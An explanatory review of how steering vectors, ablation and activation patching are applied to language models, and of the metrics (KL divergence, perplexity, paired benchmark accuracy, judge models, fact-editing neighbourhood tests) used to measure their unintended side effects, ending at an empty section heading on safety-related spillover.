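# Measuring the off-target effects of steering, ablating and patching the internals of language models

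## What are off-target effects, and where do they come from?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network arrives at its predictions. They get much of their evidence by changing some of the numbers the model computes along the way and observing how the output changes. If erasing a certain pattern in these numbers stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, the pattern is probably involved in refusal. Developers use the same operations to change a model's behavior without retraining it, for instance to make it less wordy.

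An off-target effect, or side effect, is any change that such an intervention causes other than the intended one. An intervention with few side effects has high specificity. Side effects are a nuisance in practice, and they also weaken experiments, because an intervention that changes many things at once gives poor evidence about any one of them. Most direct measurements come from open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with about 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

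### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, a common test subject, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h.

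Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. If u is a vector of length one in the direction for positive sentiment, then the dot product u·h (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives the strength of positive sentiment in the activation vector h. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that all concepts work this way, but enough come close for this description to be useful.

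### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets the steering strength. The usual method for computing v, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. In one of Braun's datasets, the question is whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One text in each pair ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient one. Braun subtracts the activation at one answer from the activation at the other, then averages the differences over 250 pairs. The same α can be a small push in one layer and a large one in another, because the typical size of activations varies between layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of h.

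Ablation takes something away. Much recent work ablates single features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, and most of the numbers aᵢ are zero on any given token. To ablate feature i, the researcher subtracts its contribution:

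h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

The analogous step for a whole network component is to overwrite its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves an activation hₛ, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activation hₜ at the matching place, so that h′ = hₛ. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched activation carries information about the landmark.

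A patch can also copy only part of an activation. For a single direction u of length one,

h′ = hₜ + (u·hₛ − u·hₜ)u

gives the target run the source's value along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) extends this to several directions and learns which ones to use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, rotate both activations into new coordinates, copy the chosen coordinates from source to target, and rotate back:

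h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rhₜ + DRhₛ]

R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix that picks out the coordinates to copy. Gradient descent searches for a rotation under which patching these coordinates changes the output the way changing a hypothesised variable would.

A toy network from the same paper shows why the rotation is useful. The network has two neurons and decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two numbers, and answers yes if the total exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher copies the first neuron from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), hoping to turn the first input into a 1. The total is about 1.54, so the network still answers no. Rotating the result back shows that the copy raised the first input from 0 to 0.88 but also lowered the second from 1 to 0.68, and this change to the second input is an off-target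 effect. If the researcher undoes the rotation before copying, the total is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

### What an intervention can disturb

The most visible side effects are changes in other behaviours or abilities. Braun cites an earlier finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Raj chose steering strengths that limited the losses on three standard tests, but average accuracy still fell on a fourth, a set of school mathematics problems.

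Interventions can also push activations off-distribution, making them unlike those the model produces on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this gap divergence. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, regard divergence as harmless to many claims when it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the activation doesn't change the result.

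Finally, an intervention can produce the intended output for a different reason than the one claimed. Suppose a researcher patches a direction, the model switches from "he" to "she" as predicted, and the researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to keep track of gender. That conclusion is false if the patch instead worked by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary sentences. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence pernicious.

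Unchanged benchmark scores don't rule out this failure, because they measure a model's behavior and the claim is about the mechanism behind it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added extra pathways to four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and set the thresholds so that the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. The models' decisions on those prompts did not change. Yet when Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models to change the pronoun, 81 to 100 percent of its successes got most of their effect from the added pathways, at least where the pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons. This shows that the failure can go unnoticed, but not how often it happens in unaltered models.

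### Concepts that share directions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, 2), and the directions for "concise" and "expert" are c = (1, 0) and e = (−0.6, 0.8), both of length one. The strength of concise in h is 1, and the strength of expert is (−0.6)(1) + (0.8)(2) = 1. Steering along c with strength 1 changes the activation to (2, 2), which raises concise to 2, as intended, but lowers expert to −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4. In general, adding αv changes the strength of a concept with direction e by α(v·e), which here is −0.6. The change is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles).

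One repair is to remove from c the part that lies along e, which gives v = c − (c·e)e = (0.64, 0.48). Adding this vector does not change expert, but each unit of α now raises concise by only 0.64. To recover the original gain of 1, the researcher must add (1, 0.75), a push 25 percent longer than before. The longer push is more likely to leave the normal range.

A real model cannot represent all its concepts with mutually orthogonal directions, because a space of d dimensions has at most d of them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes that some interference is therefore unavoidable, even between logically independent concepts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them almost orthogonal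 directions. A single neuron may then respond to both cats and cars, so ablating it affects both.

Each overlap can be tiny, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. But with 40,000 such features, the combined leak (the square root of the summed squares) is about three times the length of the push itself. The model can tolerate interference in ordinary use because few features are active at once and its nonlinear steps filter out small disturbances. A strong push along one direction enlarges all the leaks in proportion, and some of them plausibly become too large to filter out.

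Prompting a model to be concise, without any steering, can also make it seem less expert. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to be concise and had a model judge whether the result or a neutral reply seemed more expert. The concise reply won 25.6 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. It was also usually shorter, which left less room to display knowledge. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the two concepts are related, or from how the judge model rates expertise, and choosing a better steering direction would not remove that part. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since asking for efficiency also shortened the replies but lowered the win rate less, to 37.8 percent.

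### Nonlinear layers and impure contrasts

Overlapping directions do not explain every side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested the repair from the two-dimensional example by removing, at each layer, a steering vector's component along the direction for an untargeted behaviour. The corrected vector still produced the targeted behaviour, but it could also still produce the untargeted one.

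Nonlinearity is one likely cause of off-target effects. The output of later layers does not change in proportion to their input, so directions that are orthogonal at the point of intervention can mix in those layers. Many networks also contain units that output zero until their input crosses a threshold, and an intervention can push a unit past it. Grant and colleagues give an example of a small circuit with three such units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input of either class activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the circuit classify it as A, as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, that result comes entirely from the third unit. Adding the difference lowers one of this input's coordinates from 0 to -0.5, a value no ordinary input has there, which helps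 activate the third unit.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher ablates the ones that normally do a job, and they cite a finding that the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. The ablation therefore changes the activity of parts of the network that the researcher did not ablate, and it makes the ablated part look less important than it is.

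Some side effects come from the examples used to compute the steering vector. Averaging over contrasting pairs cancels random differences but keeps consistent ones. Suppose that concise and expert were orthogonal, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but that the concise example texts were less expert by 0.6 on average. The mean difference would be (1, −0.6), and steering with it would lower expert by 0.6, as before. Better-matched examples would fix this problem, but not the earlier one, where the directions were not orthogonal. Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that they gave vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. Perhaps each vector picked up something of its own prompt format, though the result would be the same if the behaviour had several directions of its own.

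Patching has the same weakness, because it traces whatever differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from an Italian version of a prompt about the Colosseum locates where the model stores the language, while changing only the landmark to the Louvre locates where it stores the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Louvre would change both, so the researcher could not easily tell their effects apart.

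### Control and explanation

How much a side effect matters depends on whether the intervention is meant to control a model, so that it behaves as its operator wants, or to explain how the model works when left alone. If a company steers its assistant to be concise and the assistant then sounds less expert, the company has a problem, but a researcher who claims only that the direction influences brevity is still right. If the steering works through a hidden pathway, the company still gets the output it wanted, but the researcher has drawn a false conclusion. The exact claim matters too. Divergence that cancels out when a layer multiplies by W is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, as Grant and colleagues note, but it can mislead someone who studies the individual weights.

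Being able to control a model's behaviour is weak evidence that one has explained it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a direction aligned with entropy, the spread of a model's predictions, which may work well for steering without representing what the model believes. Raj found that learned directions changed the target behaviour far more than random directions of the same length, but declined to conclude that a learned direction is the unique representation of the behaviour. Conversely, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers can identify and causally validate a mechanism and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, partly because of backup components.

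Hidden pathways can still become a problem for control, because a developer needs the intervention to work in untested situations. Grant and colleagues extend their circuit with a signal that represents context. While the signal is below 0.75, the circuit classifies the altered B input as A, as intended. Above 0.75, it classifies the input as a new class, C, which the signal would ordinarily trigger only on reaching 1. A developer who tested the intervention only at signal values below 0.75 would not see this side effect.

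## How can collateral change be turned into a number?

To measure an off-target effect, a researcher picks inputs on which the intervention should change nothing, then compares the model's outputs with and without it. The comparison can use the model's full next-token probabilities, only whether an answer is correct, or a person's judgment of a whole reply. The same intervention can look harmless on one of these measures and damaging on another.

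### KL divergence

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let P be these probabilities in the unchanged model and Q the probabilities after the intervention. The KL divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln[P(w)/Q(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

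KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085 nats

The first token is still the most likely, so a model that always outputs its top choice would give the same answer as before, and its accuracy would not change. If the model instead sampled from its probabilities, it would pick that token half the time, down from 70 percent.

Researchers usually average KL over many prompts, which can hide concentrated damage. A mean of 0.015 nats over 100 prompts could come from a tiny shift on every prompt, or from a shift of 1.5 nats on one prompt and none on the other 99. KL also depends on the order of the two distributions, P from the unchanged model and Q from the changed one. If an intervention raises the probability of a wrong token from 0.001 to 0.1 and lowers that of the only other token from 0.999 to 0.9, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.10, but KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37. The usual order, KL(P‖Q),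 therefore gives relatively little weight to new mistakes. KL also rises whether a change is good or bad. For example, it rises if a model starts to answer "MIT" where it used to write the name out in full, even though the change is harmless.

On text where the target concept appears, plain KL also counts the intended change. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) excludes that change by merging pairs of tokens that differ only in the target concept. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" 0.5, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4, and a researcher steers it from male to female. Steering that changed only gender would give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Plain KL is 0.64, but "father" and "mother" together have 0.6 before and after, so the off-target KL is zero. Steering that also made "friend" more likely might give 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7. "Mother" is again five times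 as likely as "father", so the steering worked equally well, but the merged probabilities went from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7), and the off-target KL is 0.19.

Park and colleagues used this to compare two ways of steering the final layer of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at equal levels of success. Comparing at equal success is good practice for any measure, because a weaker intervention nearly always does less harm. When they added a vector in the ordinary way to make verbs third-person, some probability shifted to unrelated words such as "to". They also found the ranking of off-target tokens could change a lot while KL stayed low, so they measured rank changes separately. The method requires a list of token pairs, which is easy to write for gender but hard to imagine for something like honesty.

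### Loss and perplexity

Loss compares the model's predictions with real text instead of with the original model's predictions. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

An increase in loss on ordinary text shows that the model now predicts the text less well, and the test needs no labelled answers. But better predictions in some places can cancel out worse ones elsewhere. If the three tokens from before come next in 60, 25 and 15 percent of cases in real text, the intervention lowers the loss from 0.962 to 0.958 and perplexity from 2.62 to 2.61. By this measure it slightly improved the model's predictions, although the KL between the original and changed predictions is 0.085 nats.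 The rise in loss would equal the KL only if the text followed the unchanged model's probabilities.

Loss on human text is also a poor measure of how the model writes on its own, when it must continue from its own mistakes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a paper on rewriting single facts in a model's weights, therefore scored the variety of two- and three-token sequences in generated text. After fine-tuning (ordinary further training) on a new fact, the score of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J fell from 622 to 388 because its text had become repetitive.

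### Benchmark accuracy

People care about accuracy on standard tests. If an assistant loses ten points in mathematics, its developer knows something is wrong without having to interpret a KL divergence. But small losses are hard to distinguish from noise, particularly if the researcher treats the scores before and after the intervention as independent.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before an intervention and 680 after it. Treated as two separate samples, the change is −2.0 points with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −6.1 to +2.1, which is compatible with no damage at all. But both models answered the same questions. Suppose that 35 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The standard error of the paired difference is

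√(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.0070

and the interval is now −3.4 to −0.6 points, so the damage is fairly clear. The pairing also shows that 50 answers changed their correctness, which the net loss of 20 conceals. A paired interval that includes zero is still no proof of safety. Its lower end gives the largest loss that the data leave plausible, and a study with few questions can leave a large one.

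In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics for steering methods, and subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they ask 20 questions for each of 500 steered concepts. One changed answer changes a concept's score by five points, so the result for a single concept means little and the average over concepts is the usable number. They score the multiple-choice tests from the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model could in principle keep choosing the right letter after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph.

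### Judge models

Researchers often use a second language model to score open-ended replies. In SteerScope, GPT-4o-mini gives each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expression of the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. A judge model can detect that a reply is fluent but off-topic, which neither perplexity nor a multiple-choice test would reveal. This three-level scale is coarse, so a reply can get noticeably worse without its score dropping.

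A judge's biases are a bigger concern. If it scores every reply half a point too high for fluency, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts the unsteered model's score, but if it scores long replies higher and steering makes replies shorter, the error remains. Cho and colleagues' comparison of concise and neutral replies had this problem.

The best check is to have people mark a sample of the same replies. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, did this for a judge that marks factual answers, and found that it agreed with people better than exact text matching did. Another check is to use more than one judge, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does when re-scoring part of its Gemma-3-4B results, though two judges can share a bias. Chance can also inflate raw agreement. If two judges each call 90 percent of replies fluent, they will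 agree on 82 percent even if they assign the labels at random. An observed agreement of 91 percent is then only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

### Scoring success together with specificity

An intervention that does nothing has no side effects, so a specificity score needs to be paired with a second score that measures whether the intended change took place.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose such a pair for experiments that alter a property inside a model. Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT, an older language model, must fill the blank with "lock" or "locks". The intervention changes whether BERT's activation represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, but should leave the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. To check this, they train separate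 classifiers, called validation probes, to predict each property from the activation.

Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output for the target property and the output the intervention aimed for. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the aim is "plural" with probability 1 and the probe gives 0.95, completeness is 0.95. Selectivity is computed from the change in the probe's output for the other property, divided by the largest change possible from where it started. If that probe goes from 0.9 plural to 0.7, the distance is 0.2, the largest possible is 0.9, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is

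2 × 0.95 × 0.78 / (0.95 + 0.78) ≈ 0.86

In BERT's final layer, AlterRep, which pushes the activation to the opposite value of the property, reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. INLP, which uses the same kind of classifiers to erase the property, had a similar selectivity of 0.78 but a completeness of only 0.33, for a reliability of 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may be partly responsible for the low score. Every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so the probes had no examples of activations with the number erased and may have classified them incorrectly. Any probe-based score may be inaccurate for the same reason when the intervention produces unusual activations. Researchers have still used these scores on newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026).

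*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for patching, scores the model's answers instead of using probes. It takes a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and patches in a feature from a run on a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the answer changes as intended. *RAVEL* then applies the same patch to "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The Iso (isolation) score is the share of such answers that stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of Cause and Iso.

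A plain average can give a method a middling score even if it does well on only one of two measures. RAVEL's final score is the average of Cause and Iso. RAVEL generally keeps only prompts the model answers correctly, so a patch that changed nothing would have a Cause of about 0, an Iso of about 100 and a final score of about 50. On Llama 2-7B, with entities held out from training, replacing the entire activation scored 40.5, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6, DAS scored 56.5, and a version of DAS trained on both goals scored 60.1. A harmonic mean would give the patch that changed nothing a score of about 0, and it might change the ranking of the other methods.

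A low Iso score doesn't always mean the method is flawed. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested could separate a city's country from its language, which suggests that the model itself links the two. The score also depends on what counts as off-target. An edit that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but the Iso score for "country" treats the new continent as an error.

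The overall score also depends on when the researcher combines the individual scores. SteerScope takes the harmonic mean of the three judge scores for each reply, then averages over replies. Suppose a method produces one reply that scores 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another that scores 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so the method scores 0 overall. Averaging over replies first would give 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2 out of 2, even though neither reply both expressed the concept and answered the question.

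### Tests for edited facts

Many of these ideas come from work on fact editing, in which researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question. Early tests checked for side effects by asking the model about an unrelated fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, this test found almost no change. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and 23.2 to 24.9 percent afterward, depending on the editing method. The paper argued that damage was most likely on related subjects, such as other physicists when an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine.

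Its dataset, CounterFact, therefore includes neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of these prompts on which the true answer is still more probable than the answer the edit inserted. The table gives the results for GPT-J. ROME is the paper's own editing method, and MEND uses a trained helper network to compute the weight changes. The plain averages were added for comparison.

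| Method | Edit works | Works when rephrased | Neighbourhood score | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 23.6 |

Fine-tuning scores slightly higher than MEND on the plain average, even though it spoiled the answers about nearly 90 percent of the neighbours. It scores far lower on the harmonic mean, but that measure also gives almost the same score to a badly damaged model and an unedited one. A single combined score therefore can't replace the separate scores used to calculate it.

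*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) introduced CounterFact+, a version of this test that puts a sentence stating the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt states that her mother tongue is English and continues with "The native language of Montesquieu is". ROME had done well on the original test, but its neighbourhood score on GPT-J fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with the added sentence. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so about 20 points of ROME's drop probably come from the distracting sentence and the other 26 from the edit. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, scored best on the old prompts (0.82), while a constrained form of fine-tuning scored best on the new ones (0.54).

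The neighbourhood score has a second gap because it compares only two answers. After GPT-2-medium was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, it also became more likely to output "Vatican", which comparing "Paris" with "Rome" would miss. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added KL divergence over all tokens. For ROME on GPT-J, it was about five times higher on the new prompts than on the old. Their values are around 0.00002, while later work on comparable methods reports several tenths of a nat. Averaging over a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens instead of summing would produce a gap of about that size, but their formula is a sum. It seems wise to compare KL values only within a paper.

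Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an accuracy test can miss in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Locality is the editing field's word for specificity. They made 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeated this with weaker and weaker protection for other facts. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7 to 87.1, while mean KL rose from 0.015 to 0.552 and the share of prompts with the same top token fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent.

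Many tests mark the edited model against a dataset's answers, which the unedited model may not have given either. On ZsRE, a popular set of questions, the unedited Llama model's reply matched the official answer only about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues instead compare the edited model with the unedited one, using KL divergence and the overlap between their lists of most likely tokens. When they ranked ten editing methods on two datasets, top-token overlap gave nearly the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.97), while the two accuracy measures gave almost unrelated orders (0.28 and −0.09). But their measures use only the first token after the question, so they would miss a reply that starts well and then goes wrong.

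Such replies are common. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct answer token by token and cut off its output at the length of that answer. When Yang, Sun and colleagues let edited models write freely and had a judge mark the full reply, the average success rate fell from about 96 percent to 38.5 percent. Some models gave the right name but then kept repeating it or added something false. Their tests of long series of edits also show why success and specificity should be reported together. After 1,000 edits, a method called GRACE had a perfect locality score on all three models, but only about 2 percent of its edits worked.

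Papers from 2025 and 2026 measure collateral change in different ways. The basic measures are still those described in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), which check whether the edit works, whether it survives rephrasing, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. *EtCon* (2025) uses free generation with a judge. *SCAN* (2026) adds general tests such as MMLU, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and token overlap. *MuEdit* (November 2026) still measures locality by whether the top answer is correct. It also uses "specificity" to mean the success of the edit itself, so it helps to check definitions before comparing tables.

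### The coverage problem

Every score in this section depends on the inputs the researcher chose. ROME's side effects were nearly invisible on random facts, modest on neighbouring facts, and large when the prompt mentioned the edited subject. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most edited models did about as well as the original on MMLU questions, but differences were clearer on questions written with the particular edits in mind.

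Broad suites have similar limits. SteerScope's mathematics test uses only the easiest level of problems, and its fluency judge scores replies of at most 128 tokens, so it would miss repetition that begins later. In Canby and colleagues' experiments, selectivity covers only one other property. More sensitive formulas such as KL don't solve this, because KL on the wrong text is as uninformative as accuracy on the wrong questions. Researchers can supplement output tests with measures taken inside the model, such as the distance from normal activations or a geometric estimate of the damage, but those also require choosing a reference text.

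A larger sample improves the estimate of the failure rate only for the kind of prompt sampled. If 300 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1 percent (the 95 percent limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts). That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, even when the difference is as small as the single sentence that distinguishes the prompts in CounterFact+.

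## How large are the side effects of steering vectors?

Published measurements of steering's side effects range from no detectable loss to a loss of almost half of a model's score on a general-knowledge test. The studies differ in how strongly they steered, which method they used, what they measured and what they steered towards, and these differences seem to explain much of the variation in their results.

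Researchers at first gave little attention to the side effects of steering. In a 2024 review, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that steering often degraded a model's general performance and that papers reported this poorly. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, listed the checks in twelve papers on steering. Five tested only whether the steered text stayed coherent, three tested performance on other tasks, and four did neither, although one of those four tested a closely related behaviour.

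An early large comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. They took concepts from the labels of SAE features, 500 at a time, and steered Google's Gemma-2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) to work each concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), a scheme that SteerScope later adopted. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

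O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent reply (F = 2) that clearly expresses the concept (C = 2) but only loosely relates to the instruction (I = 1) has O = 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Prompting the model to bring in the concept beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second.

Relevance and fluency are the only side effects this score measures, so a model that could no longer do arithmetic could score as well as before. The score also rewards strong steering, because an otherwise perfect reply that never mentions the concept scores 0, while a mediocre reply rated 1 for concept, relevance and fluency scores 1. A researcher who picks the steering strength with the highest score will therefore accept a fair amount of damage.

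### A broader comparison with prompting

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues took up the same task with SteerScope and tested much more widely for damage. They compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models: 19 that change activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures how well the reply expresses the concept, and three measure whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

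Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics into a composite by dividing each change by the metric's range, counting losses as positive, and taking the unweighted average. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range. The composite can be small even when one metric has a large loss, because it is averaged with smaller changes and gains on other metrics offset it.

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, acts in every layer and learns a direction together with a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

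A-PSR still did better than prompting on some measures. On a set of 50 concepts with English instructions, it raised the larger model's concept score by 1.41, against 1.08 for prompting. But it lowered relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10, while prompting lowered each by about 0.04. By the AxBench formula, which combines the three scores, A-PSR's gain was 1.18 and prompting's was 1.03. Someone who wants the concept to be unmistakable might reasonably accept the extra damage. A-PSR lost this lead when it had less training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, its gain on the larger model was 0.91, against 1.06 for prompting.

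Weighting the metrics equally is a choice, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each whether any other method had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than prompting. When all sets were equally likely, no method did in 99.8 percent of draws on the smaller model and 99.9 percent on the larger. When the draws favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 percent. The result for prompting is therefore reliable for someone who cares about most of the eleven metrics, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two. The order of the other methods is less certain. Rankings by single metrics agreed only partly with each other on the smaller model and better on the larger, and the ranking by refusal of harmless requests agreed little with most of the others.

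For each method with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as strength increased. Very weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated score, such as general knowledge on the smaller model. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction in these cases, the improvement disappeared or became a loss. This fits the overlap between concepts described earlier better than the idea that small disturbances generally help a model.

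Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent usually did less damage for the same effect than those that compute a direction from average activations. The choice of layers may matter too. On the smaller model, with English instructions, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered fluency by 0.07 points, while S-PSR, the same method confined to a single layer, raised the concept score by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38. Several small changes may disturb the model less than one large one. The study gives weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because the single-layer methods act on layer 20 in both models, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller one and 48 percent of the way through the larger.

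These figures depend heavily on a judge model. Wu and colleagues had five people score 30 steered replies each. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is thus about as good as a human rater at this task, but neither is precise. An average over 500 concepts with ten replies each can still be informative.

### When the prompt changes language

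Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, at the same steering strength. They compared each steered reply with the unsteered model's reply in the same language, so a model that already wrote worse Korean than English wouldn't count as damaged. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model, with the English value first and the average over the other four languages second. HyperSteer uses a trained helper network to generate a steering vector, while difference in means subtracts one average activation from another.

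| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

Steering outside English expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but it often reduced relevance and fluency more. Relevance losses were larger for 11 of the 13 methods that steered well enough to compare, and fluency losses were larger for 9. With difference in means, both losses more than doubled while the intended effect stayed the same, so a developer who tested only the intended effect in Korean would have missed the larger losses.

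The pattern was milder on the larger model, where A-PSR kept 96 percent of its overall gain and prompting kept 95 percent. Relevance losses still grew for 14 of 15 methods. Some of the change could come from the judge, since the check against human raters used English replies.

### Spillover between safety-related behaviours

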